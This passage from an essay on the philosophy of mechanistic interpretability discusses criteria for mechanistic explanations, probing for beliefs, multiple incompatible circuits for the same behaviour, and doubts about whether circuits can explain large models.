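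This contrast may be too sharp. People often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so they don't reliably override their shortcuts either. Gurnee and colleagues also found that many computations in Claude share a small set of representations, called the J-space, which suggests more coordination than a committee of isolated members would have. Even if the contrast with people fails, one still has to examine a model's answer to know whether it came from a rule or a shortcut, or test the model on cases where the two would give different answers.

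### When a mechanism counts as an explanation

All of these claims rest on descriptions of mechanisms, and philosophers disagree about what such a description has to achieve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it to explain the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, give the causal steps without gaps, and be falsifiable. "Ice cream sales rise on days with shark attacks" fails the causal requirement even if it predicts sales well, because hot weather causes both.

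They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. Suppose a network computes 4 × 6 by adding 6 four times. An explanation in which it looks up 24 in a table is behaviourally faithful but wrong about the steps. Claims about understanding usually require the stricter kind, since Block's machine would match a person's outputs perfectly.

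The first requirement excludes much of what current models do, because when a model reasons in writing or uses tools, the network is only one part of what produces the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limit of the approach. Whether the network understands and whether the whole system understands can then have different answers, much as in the dispute about Searle's Chinese room.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it stands for, such as a bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The argument from attention maps confuses the two. Attention weights describe how vehicles move between positions, while a claim to understand the sentence is about content.

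Researchers can identify the concepts a model represents without knowing how it combines them into a thought. "Ana thanked Bea" and "Bea thanked Ana" involve the same two people and the same action, so a researcher who found features for all three wouldn't know which sentence the model had represented. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore argues that researchers should look for attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. He proposes "thought logging" as a central challenge, which would mean recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. The log would have to distinguish between different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing that the house is on fire and wanting it to be.

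Researchers have made some progress on belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could predict from a model's vectors whether a statement was true, and took this to reveal what the model believed. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes didn't generalise well, and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the directions they found to check whether these affected the model's outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein now treat belief as a matter of degree, which depends on how fully a state meets four requirements.

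### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often write as if a task had only one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check "A or B" and "A and B", and answer yes if only the first is true. Another is to check "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes if either is true. When both inputs are true, the first procedure has two true intermediate values and the second has two false ones, so they can't both be the right account of the same steps.

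Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each candidate, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for another input, made the matching change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Starting from the network instead of an algorithm, they also found many parts that could each do the whole task alone, and several consistent interpretations of each part.

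This is troubling because interventions are supposed to separate true explanations from coincidences. They rule out many false explanations, but in these networks they did not rule out incompatible ones. XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives few chances to detect a wrong explanation, so the problem may be less severe for richer tasks. But nobody can check every candidate explanation in a large model, since even a graph with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of them.

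Williams and colleagues would welcome some of this variety. They think interpretability researchers should stop looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists similarly describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and no level is the only real one. As an example of a different format, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recalls studies from the 1990s that described a recurrent network as moving between a few states, with no circuit diagram.

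But pluralism doesn't resolve the problem Méloux and colleagues raise, because they deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. It is also hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that every network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to uncover. Méloux and colleagues consider giving up uniqueness and asking only that explanations help people predict and control a model. That could be enough for an engineer, but not for someone who wants to know whether a network applies a rule or a table, because both accounts may pass the same tests.

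In larger models, some of the variety seems harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters continue a repeated sequence of tokens, which is what induction heads do. They used common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and automatically extracted a circuit each time, for a total of 75. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, which could look like evidence of a special mechanism for rare tokens.

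Further tests gave no reliable evidence of that. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the conditions achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests found two mechanisms. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside one component.

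They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. When a circuit includes a connection from one head to another, many researchers test it with all of the first head's outgoing connections kept, not just the one they claim matters. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A published circuit may therefore work well only because the test included much more of the network.

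### Whether circuits can explain large models

Sceptics doubt that this kind of research can ever explain a large model. Williams and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) for the criticism that the field is reductionist, meaning it tries to explain a complex system entirely through its smallest parts. Knowing every molecule of air wouldn't by itself give anyone a useful account of a storm. Some results so far support the sceptics, such as Lindsey and colleagues' report that they got no satisfying insight from most of the prompts they tried.

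Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels and that an explanation can stop at whichever is useful. They also want researchers to use behaviour more, especially errors and unusual cases, to narrow down the possible mechanisms. Their reply answers the charge of reductionism, but it doesn't show that a short, accurate description of large models exists at any level.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that assumption openly. A model might rely on "alien concepts" that affect its behaviour but that people could never understand, even with good explanations and tools. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant. In its weak form, the principle is that people can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour. They offer no argument that this is true, and say that researchers may need to change direction if it is false.

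One argument that well-trained networks contain something worth explaining is that their success on new data would be a miracle if their internal states corresponded to nothing in the world. This is a reasonable argument for some correspondence, but shortcuts can also succeed on new data that resemble the old. Even if there is a correspondence, people might not be able to understand it, because a network might track something real for which nobody has a concept.

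The sceptics' doubts weaken the argument that a model lacks an ability more than the argument that it has one. Researchers did not have to explain all of Othello-GPT to show that it uses an internal representation of the board, so a very incomplete account can be enough to show that a model has a particular ability. Inferring from the mechanism that a model lacks an ability requires a nearly complete account. If the sceptics are right that nobody will ever have such an account of a large model, then no one can use its circuits to prove that it understands nothing.
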